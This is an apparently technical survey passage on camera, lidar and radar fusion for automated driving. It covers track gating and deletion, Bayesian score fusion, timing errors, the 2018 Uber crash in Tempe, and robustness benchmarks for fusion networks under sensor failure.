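Several missed detections in a row widen this gate. If the prediction's standard error grows to 1.2 metres, the gate extends to 3.8 metres. The tracker is then more likely to find the pedestrian again, but also more likely to match the track to a ghost detection or another person nearby. *Radar-Informed 3D Multi-Object Tracking under Adverse Conditions* (2026) names mismatches as the main cause of identity switches, in which a track jumps from one object to another.

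A detection with a large position error falls outside the track's gate. The track then goes without an update, and the rejected detection may start a track of its own. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) therefore notes that one large position error can count as both a miss and a ghost.

Gating works only if the assumed uncertainties are realistic. Chiu and colleagues estimated these uncertainties from training data. When they used default values, their overall tracking score fell from 56.1 to 41.7 out of 100. They also tried matching by the overlap between predicted and detected boxes, which works badly for small objects because a slight displacement can leave no overlap. With a required overlap of 25%, the score for pedestrians was 21.6, compared with 75.5 when matching by Mahalanobis distance.

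A detection with the right position but the wrong class can fail to match its track. Autoware's default table allows pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles to match one another, and cars, trucks, buses and trailers to match one another, but it allows no matches between the two groups. Unknown objects match only unknown objects. A track therefore continues if the label changes from "bicycle" to "pedestrian" but breaks if it changes from "car" to "bicycle".

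### Updating a track

Once the tracker has matched a detection to a track, the filter combines the two:

K = Σ̂HᵀS⁻¹

μ = μ̂ + K(o − Hμ̂)

Σ = (I − KH)Σ̂

I is the identity matrix, and the gain K sets how far the detection moves the estimate. In the example, K is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36, so a detection 0.5 metres from the prediction moves the estimate by 0.18 metres, and the standard error falls from 0.30 to 0.24 metres. The equation for Σ does not contain the detection o, so the computed uncertainty shrinks by the same amount whether the detection is right or wrong. A ghost inside the gate therefore moves the track and lowers its computed uncertainty.

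The filter assumes that detection errors average out over time, but many do not. A camera detector that overestimates a person's height may place them at 55 metres instead of 50 in every frame. If the filter assumes random errors with a standard deviation of 2 metres, then after 16 detections it calculates a standard error of about 0.5 metres for its estimate, which is still 5 metres off. If a lidar detector with a standard error of 0.2 metres then reports the person at 50 metres, the two positions differ by 5 / √(0.25 + 0.04) = 9.3 standard deviations. The tracker rejects the correct report and may start a second track for the same person.

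Smaller errors can matter if they are sideways. According to *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, an error of about 1 metre, which the paper takes to be half a lane's width, can put an object in the wrong lane.

### Creating and deleting tracks

Trackers usually wait for several detections before they treat a new object as real. Chiu and colleagues required matches in three consecutive frames and deleted a track after two consecutive frames without a match. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) requires a minimum number of updates, for example three to five. MathWorks' *trackerjpda system object* describes confirming or deleting a track based on its estimated probability of existing instead of a count of detections.

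The waiting period removes most isolated ghosts. If a ghost appears at the same spot in 5% of frames at random, the chance of three in a row is 1 in 8,000. But a radar reflection from a wall can last much longer and move like a real person, so the tracker may confirm it. In *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), a radar ghost became a false person in the fused output, though the error later disappeared. The tracker also used each sensor to continue tracks when the other missed an object.

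Waiting for three detections in a row takes longer when the detector misses objects more often. If it detects an object with probability p in each frame, independently of the other frames, the average wait is 1/p + 1/p² + 1/p³ frames. This gives 3.3 frames for p = 0.95 and 9.1 for p = 0.6. At ten frames per second, the difference is nearly 0.6 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 8 metres.

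Deleting a track too early also causes delay, because the tracker has no history for the object when it is detected again. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) measured this effect by making the vehicle ahead disappear from the car's perception. On highways, disappearances longer than 0.4 seconds delayed emergency braking by an average of 0.6 seconds and led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. The collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as newly detected.

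Some trackers keep lost objects for longer, but this also keeps false objects in the world model for longer. The multi-camera tracker in *Fully Distributed Multi-View 3D Tracking in Real-Time* (2026) continues to predict a lost object's position and can pass its identity and history to a new track nearby. *Radar-Informed 3D Multi-Object Tracking under Adverse Conditions* looks for radar points near tracks that have no matching detection, but it first removes stationary radar points, so this step helps little with a stopped lorry.

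### Combining scores from two sensors

The tracker must also combine the sensors' evidence that an object exists. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling*, derive a rule for this from Bayes' theorem. It assumes that, given whether the object is there, one sensor's measurement reveals nothing further about the other's. The rule is simplest in log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

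logit(p) = logit(p₁) + logit(p₂) − logit(p₀)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities from the two sensors, and p₀ is the prior, the probability before either sensor's reading. With a prior of 0.5, the last term is zero, so the log-odds add.

Suppose the lidar detector gives a 0.7 probability of an obstacle ahead, while the camera faces a low sun and its detector gives 0.01.

| Camera's value | Lidar log-odds | Camera log-odds | Sum | Fused probability |
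|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (raw score) | 0.85 | −4.60 | −3.75 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 (calibrated for glare) | 0.85 | −0.41 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| None (treated as missing) | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

With the raw score, camera data badly degraded by glare outweighs data from a working lidar. The formula is correct, but the score of 0.01 is not a true probability. It would be a reasonable estimate in clear light, when the detector rarely scores a real obstacle that low. In glare, real obstacles often get low scores too, so the score is only weak evidence that the road is empty.

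When a detector reports nothing, Chen and colleagues treat its output as missing and leave the other sensor's probability unchanged. They developed the method for colour and thermal cameras, and colour cameras often miss people at night. In good conditions, however, the lack of a detection can be useful evidence. Suppose a lidar gives a 0.7 probability that an obstacle is present, but a camera detector reports nothing. If the camera detector finds 95% of obstacles in daylight and falsely reports one in 5% of empty places, the probability should fall to 0.11. If it finds only 10% of obstacles in glare, with the same rate of false reports, the probability should fall only to 0.69. A fixed rule for missing detections will therefore be wrong in at least one of these conditions.

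Averaging the scores is less sensitive to one bad value and would give 0.36 in the glare example. However, averaging does not raise the combined score when sensors agree. For scores of 0.80 and 0.70, the average is 0.75, while the Bayesian rule gives 0.90. Averaging also performed worse than the Bayesian rule in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

In *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection*, Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when calibration does not change with the weather. They converted camera and lidar scores into log-likelihood ratios, which measure how much more common a score is for real pedestrians than for false detections. One version used ratios from clear-weather data, and a second used a small network to adjust those ratios based on the camera image around each detection. The table shows the average precision for pedestrians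 in clear weather and in simulated fog.

| Visibility | Camera alone | Lidar alone | Fixed calibration | Adjusted calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 75 m | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 50 m | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 30 m | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Even with fixed calibration, fusion was better than either sensor alone at every fog level. Adjusting the calibration recovered part of the loss, but the network had trained on the same three levels of simulated fog, so the gain may be smaller in real weather. The network also uses the camera image to assess conditions, which could be a weakness when the camera is failing.

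Engineers can also limit a sensor's influence by hand. Autoware has separate settings for trusting each input's existence probability, class, size and heading, and all of these settings are on by default.

### Late and misaligned measurements

An object may move after the sensor measures it but before the tracker receives the detection. The resulting position error is the object's speed multiplied by the timing error. *StreamLTS* (2024), which studies lidar data shared between vehicles, notes that an offset of at least 0.11 seconds shifts an object moving at 60 km/h by more than 1.8 metres. A tracker with a 1.5-metre gate would reject that detection.

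A pedestrian walks only about 15 centimetres in that time, but the car's own movement can cause a larger error. If the tracker combines an old detection with the car's current position, it places even a stationary pedestrian 1.5 metres too far ahead when the car is travelling at 50 km/h. The racing system avoids this by calculating where the car was at the time of the measurement.

Measurements can also arrive out of order, as when a radar report reaches the tracker after a camera report that describes a later moment. The filter in *Evaluation of an Uncertainty-Aware Late Fusion Algorithm* (Fadili, Lecrosnier and colleagues, 2025) handles this by storing past states. When a late detection arrives, the filter returns to the stored state from just before the measurement, applies the update and predicts forward to the present. If a measurement is slightly ahead of the main sensor's timeline,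 the filter first predicts forward to that time. It discards measurements that are too far from the current time, so a long delay results in a missed detection.

In tests with artificial noise added to nuScenes labels, this method had precision and recall of at least 99.5%. The tests assumed that every object had the right class and that position errors were random and averaged zero. They did not cover large clock errors or sensors that point in slightly the wrong direction, and Fadili and colleagues warn that extreme misalignment might degrade performance.

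A Kalman filter handles misalignment poorly because misalignment shifts every detection from a sensor in the same way. If a camera points 1 degree too far left, its detections are off by 0.9 metres at a distance of 50 metres and by 1.7 metres at 100 metres. The tracker would match nearby objects correctly but might create two tracks for each distant one. A timing error can have the same effect. When a car turns at 20 degrees per second, an error of 0.05 seconds also shifts detections by 1 degree.

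Slow computers also cause delays. *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) measured processing times in Autoware and Apollo, Baidu's driving software. On their test computer, Apollo took an average of 116 milliseconds to detect objects in a lidar scan. The recordings supplied 20 scans per second, twice Apollo's default rate, and the software dropped 52.7% of them. Because Apollo's fusion waits for lidar, a slow lidar detector also delays the use of camera detections.

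Pham and colleagues added four vehicles to a simulated drive with Autoware. The share of lidar frames that took more than 100 milliseconds to process rose from 13.8% to 23%, although detection accuracy stayed the same. Some objects went undetected for more than a second, so the tracker deleted them. When they reappeared, the tracker had no history for them, so the software predicted their paths badly and kept replanning, and the car stopped indefinitely. In a separate test that never dropped more than two frames in a row, the predicted paths changed little.

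### Why misses in a row matter

How often a detector misses an object many times in a row depends on whether one miss makes the next more likely. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that five particular frames in a row are all misses is

0.05⁵ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷

If each miss makes another miss in the next frame 90% likely, the chance is

0.05 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.033

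This is about 100,000 times higher, even though the average miss rate is the same. The second assumption is often more realistic because causes such as glare or a dirty lens usually last for many frames. In this example, a run of misses lasts ten frames on average.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker loses the stopped vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and another five misses lead to a crash. With the figures above, the chance of 14 misses in a row is about 1.3% if the misses are correlated and practically zero if they are independent.

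*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. More frequent detection reduced collisions only until the detection rate reached about 75%. The length of the longest gap between detections had a much larger effect.

Safety engineers therefore need to know how misses cluster. *The missing link* (2021) proposes setting a limit on the probability of each dangerous sequence of errors. For example, repeated position errors could make an oncoming car seem slower than it is and lead to a dangerous left turn. The limit must account for conditions such as rain or snow, which can cause errors in many frames at once.

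### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had lidar, radar and cameras. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the sequence. Radar produced the first label in the table, and lidar produced the others.

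| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
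| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Every time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. The radar had estimated her speed at the first detection, but when lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object with no known velocity. Whenever a label lasted long enough to build up a short history, the software predicted a path from that history and a typical goal for the class. It expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane, so it predicted she would travel alongside the car instead of crossing in front of it. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software assumed they would stay where they were.

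Correct classification would have helped, but Uber's software also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the measured movement of someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian. If the software had kept the same track through the label changes, that track could have shown the pedestrian moving steadily towards the car's lane. Autoware's default matching table would not connect the labels "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" either, so this weakness is not unique to Uber's software.

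At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around an object it had classified as stationary. At 1.2 seconds, with the car travelling at 43 mph, it predicted that the pedestrian would be fully in the car's path, and steering around her was no longer possible. The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to take over. Uber had added this delay out of concern that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began.

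The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the software then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent a collision, not merely to reduce the impact speed. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

Removing the one-second delay alone would probably not have prevented the collision. The software limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, and only 1.2 seconds remained. The delay mattered less than the preceding four seconds, when the sensors detected the woman but the software did not predict a collision.

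### The official cause and Uber's changes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because she was distracted throughout the trip by her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and up again about 1 second before it. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond.

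The investigators also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing operators poorly, and lacking measures against their tendency to stop paying attention when automation usually works. They attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one in autumn 2017, and it rarely checked the videos of operators at work. Other contributing factors were the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

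Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radars might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. In a reconstruction by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, a standard Volvo XC90 either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

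When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, its software kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed and accounted for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Uber had removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and let braking increase faster, at up to 20 m/s³. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and each car again had two operators.

Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018. It classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The result supports the changes as a whole, but it does not show how much keeping the track history would have helped, because the new software also classified her correctly.

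Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. But its tests were then limited to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, while the car in Tempe had been travelling at up to 45 mph. A faster car has to react to objects farther away, where detections are less reliable, so the low-speed tests are weak evidence that false alarms would remain rare at the original speed.

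## How errors spread when a neural network fuses the sensors

A tracker that combines object lists receives a sensor's error as a missing, false or misplaced detection, which it can sometimes reject. In feature-level fusion, the error enters the shared representation before any object is detected, so it can also affect objects that the other sensor measured well. Most published tests of this problem use camera and lidar recordings from nuScenes.

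### Placing both sensors on one grid

Many later studies use BEVFusion, a network from 2022, as their baseline. (Two research groups published similar networks under that name.) *SB-BEVFUSION* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) describes BEVFusion's stages.

An image network first converts each camera picture into a coarser array of feature vectors, each a list of learned numbers that describes one part of the picture. For each part, the network estimates a probability for each of many possible distances. In a step called lifting, it copies the features to points along the line of sight, weights them by these probabilities, and uses the camera's position and angle to find the grid cell for each point.

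The lidar branch already has distances. It merges the last ten sweeps, corrects them for the car's movement and sorts the points into voxels. A second network turns the voxels into features on the same BEV grid.

Each cell now has a lidar vector and a camera vector, and BEVFusion joins them end to end:

F_fused = [F_lidar ; F_camera]

ŷ = E(F_fused)

E stands for the rest of the network. Its first part, the BEV encoder, combines each cell with its neighbours, and a detection head then produces the list of objects ŷ.

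### Object queries

Other networks start from candidate objects instead of a filled grid. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, build on this design. The network keeps a fixed set of object queries, each with a reference position in space, and compares every query with the features from both sensors. The weight of feature n is

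aₙ = exp(q·kₙ / √D) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ / √D)

Here q is the query's vector, kₙ is a vector computed from feature n, and D is the length of these vectors. The query collects information from all features in proportion to their weights. After several rounds, the query yields one object or nothing.

CMT, a widely used network of this type, keeps camera and lidar features separate and gives each feature a code for its position in space, so the two kinds do not have to fall in the same cell. TransFusion creates its queries from the lidar data and then adds image features to them, so an object without lidar points may never get a query.

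### How one bad input harms the result

Suppose a pedestrian stands 30 metres ahead and the grid cells are 0.6 metres wide. In good light the network gives 80% probability to the correct distance, so most of the camera's evidence reaches the cell with the lidar points. In the dark it might give 20% to the correct distance and 50% to 33 metres. Half of the camera's evidence then lands five cells behind the pedestrian, where the lidar has measured empty space.

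If a misaligned camera points 3 degrees away from its assumed direction, its features for a cyclist 40 metres ahead land 2.1 metres to one side. The BEV encoder can correct small shifts because it combines neighbouring cells. With a larger shift, it receives the cyclist's shape and appearance in separate places, and the network may report one cyclist, two or none.

When a sensor is missing, the network receives combinations of values that did not occur in training. With lidar, the network can also learn that no points means no object, because cells without lidar points almost never contained a labelled object during training. If the lidar fails, its part of the grid looks the same as it would on an empty street.

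Training also makes the network rely more on the more accurate sensor. Suppose a lidar feature and a camera feature measure the same quantity, with standard errors of 0.1 and 0.5. The weighted average with the smallest error weights them in the ratio 1/0.1² to 1/0.5², or 100 to 4, so lidar gets about 96% of the weight and the camera about 4%. The result then falls by about 4% if the camera feature drops to zero, but by about 96% if the lidar feature does, even though the camera feature alone would still be a usable estimate.

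Queries avoid some of these problems, but the weights each query gives to the features always add up to 1. If a query's match score is 2 for a lidar feature and 1 for a camera feature, the weights are 73% and 27%. If glare changes the camera feature so that its score rises to 4, the lidar feature's weight falls to 12%, even though nothing is wrong with the lidar.

### Losing a whole sensor

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, Yu, Tao and colleagues proposed a reasonable minimum standard for fusion networks. When one sensor fails, the network should do no worse than a detector built for the other sensor alone. Their benchmark, nuScenes-R, simulates seven faults, including missing cameras, mud on the lens, a narrower lidar view and frozen data.

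The table gives mAP in percent for complete sensor loss, mostly from tests by Park and colleagues. The sensor-loss scores for MoME, their own network, come from a rerun by Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) in *Repair Before You Fuse*. For the last column, Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) misaligned the lidar by 2 degrees and 0.2 metres in *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*. Their scores on clean data differ by at most about one point from those shown.

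| Detector | Clean | No lidar | No cameras | Lidar misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D (cameras only) | 34.9 | 34.9 | 0 | 34.9 |
| CenterPoint (lidar only) | 56.2 | 0 | 56.2 | Not tested |
| TransFusion-L (lidar only) | 65.1 | 0 | 65.1 | Not tested |
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 61.6 | Not tested |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 0.2 | 58.8 | 46.8 |
| DeepInteraction | 69.9 | 0.0 | 53.9 | 45.2 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 | 48.0 |
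| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 | 50.1 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.4 | 63.2 | 52.6 |

Without lidar, three of the six fusion networks detect almost nothing, although all their cameras still work. The other three, whose designers planned for missing sensors, match or beat DETR3D.

Without cameras, all the fusion networks except DeepInteraction score higher than the CenterPoint baseline, but none matches the TransFusion-L baseline, which is the lidar-only version of TransFusion. Training TransFusion to use cameras therefore lowered its score by 3.5 points when the cameras were missing.

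Losing a single camera can make a fusion network score lower than a detector that uses no cameras. In tests by Yu and colleagues, MVX-Net, an older fusion network, scored 61.0%, but this fell to 47.8% without the front camera and to 17.5% with only the front camera. CenterPoint scored 56.8% without any cameras.

Partial lidar faults show how little some networks use their cameras. When the researchers limited the lidar to 120 degrees in front, a third of the full circle, BEVFusion kept 31% of its mAP. That is about what it would have kept if it had detected nothing in the other two thirds, where the cameras still had a clear view. When they removed the lidar points from about half of the objects, TransFusion's score fell from 66.9% to 34.6%.

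The misalignment column is harder to interpret because fusion did not cause the whole drop. Turning the lidar by 2 degrees shifts the measured position of an object 50 metres away by 1.7 metres, which is enough to fail the stricter nuScenes distance limits. A lidar-only detector would therefore also score lower in this test.

### When a bad image is worse than none

A damaged sensor can do more harm than a missing one. Dong, Thakkar and colleagues kept the lidar data clean while they switched off all six cameras in one test, severely darkened the images in another and simulated water on the lenses in a third.

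| Detector | Clean | Cameras off | Very dark images | Water on lenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 69.2 | 62.6 | 58.8 | 60.0 |
| UniBEV | 65.3 | 56.7 | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 62.0 | 55.4 | 58.9 |
| MoME | 72.1 | 63.8 | 44.6 | 50.7 |
| SparseFusion | 70.5 | 55.4 | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| DeepInteraction | 68.9 | 53.7 | 58.8 | 54.4 |

Four of the six networks did worse with dark images or wet lenses than with no cameras. MoME, which scored highest both on clean data and without cameras, scored 44.6% in the dark. That is 19 points lower than with its cameras off, and far below what CenterPoint reaches from lidar alone. A car with such a network would detect objects better if it could recognise these conditions and switch off its cameras.

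The darkening was extreme, reducing a pixel of half brightness to about 2%. But *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes the same failure in 3D panoptic segmentation, which labels each part of a scene and separates individual objects. Sensor failures and calibration drift lowered the quality score of leading methods by 5 to 16 points. A network that estimated each sensor's reliability and gave less weight to poor image features lost only 1.2 points under sensor failure.

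### What the fusion benchmarks show

Complete failures are rare, so researchers also test milder damage. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) designed 27 corruptions at five severities, covering weather, sensor noise, motion, unusual objects and misalignment. They applied these to three datasets to create benchmarks including nuScenes-C and KITTI-C. KITTI-C has only 24 of the corruptions because KITTI lacks some of the necessary data.

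Of the 24 detectors tested, those that fused camera and lidar were generally the most robust. In simulated snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight, BEVFusion scored 7 to 10 points higher than CenterPoint, about the same lead as on clean data, so fusion still helps in much ordinary bad weather. However, fusion networks that were more robust to damaged images tended to be less robust to damaged lidar data.

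Motion errors did the most harm. One test added small errors to the car's estimate of its own movement, which the software uses to line up lidar points measured at different moments. With these errors, merging ten lidar sweeps smeared even stationary objects across the grid, and BEVFusion's mAP fell from 68.5% to 27.6%.

*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared five fusion networks under ten corruptions at three severities. In fog, visibility falls to 300, 150 or 50 metres. In the beam test, 16, 8 or 4 of the lidar's 32 beams remain. Spatial misalignment rotates the sensors relative to each other by 1 to 3 degrees in 20% to 60% of the data. The table shows how much of its NDS on clean data each network kept under corruption.

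| Corruption | CMT | SparseFusion | BEVFusion | TransFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 95% | 96% | 97% | 99% | 93% |
| Missing cameras | 97% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 84% |
| Snow | 83% | 77% | 77% | 75% | 76% |
| Fog | 81% | 77% | 75% | 75% | 58% |
| Spatial misalignment | 81% | 71% | 71% | 69% | 73% |
| Frozen frames | 79% | 78% | 74% | 78% | 77% |
| Fewer lidar beams | 79% | 69% | 68% | 63% | 66% |
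| Mean of all ten | 87% | 83% | 83% | 82% | 80% |

Darkness hardly lowers the score here, but damage that reaches the lidar lowers it much more. In a similar darkness test, the camera-only detector BEVDet kept just 29% of its score.

Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute CMT's lead to its separate camera and lidar features and to training with missing sensors. DeepInteraction mixes the two sensors early and gives them equal importance, so noise in either can spread. The researchers also consider BEVFusion especially sensitive to misalignment because it places features on the grid early, but TransFusion kept slightly less of its score than BEVFusion in the misalignment test. The five networks differ in many ways, so the benchmark results can suggest such causes but not isolate them.

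### Building a map from damaged sensors

Networks of this kind also map lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings while the car drives. In *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?*, Hao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested two such networks, MapTR and HIMap, under 13 kinds of damage to one or both sensors.

HIMap reached an mAP of 74.3% with both sensors on clean data. In the camera-failure test, it kept 63% of that score, for an mAP of about 47%, while a version trained on lidar alone reached 64.3%. MapTR fell to about 49%, also below the 55.6% of its lidar-only version. Both models therefore also fail to meet the minimum standard proposed for object detection.

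Snow that affected both sensors was far more damaging. HIMap kept only 24% of its score and MapTR 20%, while the object detectors in *MultiCorrupt* kept 75% to 83% of theirs in simulated snow. The two tests used different measures, but a car in snow could plausibly keep detecting most vehicles after it can no longer detect the lane.

Two faults together can also reduce performance more than their separate effects would predict. HIMap kept 94% of its score when another lidar interfered and 63% when the cameras failed. If the two losses were independent, it would have kept about 60% with both faults, but it kept 54%.

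### Training with sensors removed

The simplest remedy is modality dropout, which removes the camera or lidar data at random during training. The network then has to learn to detect objects with either sensor alone. *MambaFusion* (2026) used a dropout rate of 15%, and its network kept 85% of its mAP without cameras and 67% without lidar.

SB-BEVFusion, the network by Essl and colleagues, also changes the fusion step. It averages the camera and lidar features when both are present and passes on the other sensor's features when one is missing. The same BEV encoder handles all three cases (both sensors, camera only and lidar only), and training mixes them. The researchers left the image and lidar networks unchanged and trained the rest for only three passes through the enlarged data.

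| Network | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 56.4 | 1.1 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.0 |

With lidar alone, SB-BEVFusion almost matches TransFusion-L's 65.1%. With cameras alone, it scores much higher than BEVFusion but well below DETR3D. UniBEV ranks highest with cameras alone and lowest with both sensors, so it trades accuracy in normal driving for robustness.

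The gain nearly disappears when a sensor is damaged instead of missing. Averaged over five corruptions from *MultiCorrupt*, the NDS rose only from 0.527 to 0.532. SB-BEVFusion can ignore a sensor known to be absent, but it still treats a sensor that delivers bad data as present.

Modality dropout can make some problems worse. In the map tests by Hao and colleagues, HIMap kept 87% of its score after camera failure when trained with dropout, up from 63% without it. But with misaligned sensors, the share it kept fell from 77% to 72%, and MapTR's fell from 69% to 57%. Combining dropout with damaged training data and a new fusion module gave the best average result, but both networks were still more sensitive to misalignment than before.

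### Separate experts and routing

MoME (mixture of multi-modal experts) has one decoder that uses only camera features, one that uses only lidar features and one that uses both. For each object query, a small network called a router selects a decoder based on the features around the query's reference position. If mud covers part of one camera, the router can therefore send the affected queries to the lidar decoder while the other queries continue to use both sensors.

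Park and colleagues first trained the decoders on clean data. They then froze the decoders and trained the router with the lidar removed in a third of cases, the cameras removed in another third and both sensors present in the rest. They report gains over CMT of 4.2 points without lidar, 1.9 without cameras and 6.7 with a limited lidar view. The last gain is encouraging because the router had never trained on a partial failure.

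Each query passes through only one decoder, so the experts add little computation, but the complete network is still slow. In tests by Thai and colleagues, MoME took about 255 milliseconds per frame, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 metres.

*SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) also uses three decoders but gives the router a summary of the whole scene, including the weather and the time of day. During training, the network learns to match this summary to a written description of the conditions, but it doesn't need a description on the road.

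In these results, the router mattered more than the extra decoders. A single fusion decoder reached 70.7% mAP on clean data, while three decoders without routing reached only 52.4%. Adding the router brought the score back up to 70.8%, and adding the scene summary raised it to 71.1%. Training everything at once instead of in stages lowered it to 65.7%.

SARFusion scored 69.2% in simulated fog, against 54.1% for BEVFusion. Its lead over CMT is less certain. Zhao and colleagues list CMT at 61.4% in fog and 66.3% in strong sunlight, while Dong, Thakkar and colleagues list it at 66.3% in fog and 63.6% in sunlight. The 66.3% may be in the wrong column in one of the papers. If CMT's higher fog score is right, SARFusion leads by 2.9 points instead of 7.8.

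### Repairing the features

Retraining a whole detector is expensive, and a manufacturer then has to validate it again. Two methods from 2026 leave the existing network frozen and add small correction modules.

Thai and colleagues repair the features of each sensor before fusion. Their module computes a correction R(C) from the camera features C and adds it:

C′ = C + γ R(C)

The scale γ starts at zero, so the detector initially behaves as before. Training then increases the correction only where it improves detection. A similar module repairs the lidar features.

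On KITTI-C, adding both modules to Focals Conv-F, a fusion detector, raised its average precision for cars from 73.7% to 77.0% across 20 corruptions. In snow, it rose from 34.6% to 54.7%. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed, and processing time per frame rose from 43.5 to 47.0 milliseconds. RoboFusion, a separately trained system with a much larger image network, averaged 81.7% but ran at about three frames per second.

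The modules helped MoME much less. Its average score under corruption rose by one point, but its score on clean data fell by half a point. Its score did not improve when the lidar was gone, because correction requires some remaining evidence.

The Post Fusion Stabilizer by Dong, Thakkar and colleagues works on the combined grid instead. One part corrects overall shifts in the feature values, such as those caused by darkness. Another estimates the reliability of each area, and a third tries to restore features in the unreliable areas. It raised BEVFusion's mAP from 58.8% to 63.2% in very dark images and from 60.0% to 63.6% with water on the lenses. With most lidar beams missing, mAP rose from 12.1% to 17.5%, which is still very low. The module increased processing time by 8%.

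### Damage that was absent from training

The researchers trained the stabilizer on the same eight types of damage used in these tests, so the gains do not show how it would handle a new fault. One of their two further tests used simulated fog, which was not among the eight, and BEVFusion's score rose from 54.1% to 67.9% with the stabilizer. But earlier publications also report exactly 54.1%, so the two scores may come from different set-ups.

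The other test used 200 frames from the researchers' own car, without further training. The stabilizer raised mAP from 32.9% to 35.3% by day and from 24.1% to 29.2% at night. This is the better evidence because the darkness was real, but 200 frames from one car with a single camera are a small sample.

MoME, whose router was trained only on complete sensor loss, also performs well with a narrow lidar view but poorly under interference from other lidars, which adds strong noise to a small share of the points. When Thai and colleagues simulated this interference, MoME's mAP fell from 71.2% to 10.8%. BEVFusion, which has no router, still scored 67.3% in published tests that included higher severities. MoME's router may have kept relying on lidar data that looked complete, although Thai and colleagues did not examine the cause. Repairing the features raised MoME's score only to 16.3%.

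Dong, Kang and colleagues tried several general methods for varying the training data and found that these, too, improved robustness little. So far, the large gains have mostly come in tests where the damage resembles that used in training.

### Why published scores are hard to compare

Tests with the same name can give very different results. With lidar beams removed, BEVFusion scored 46.4% in the study by Park and colleagues, who left only 4 of the 32 beams, but 12.1% in the study by Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, whose test was no more severe as described. Differences in which beams were removed or how the software merged earlier sweeps could explain such a gap.

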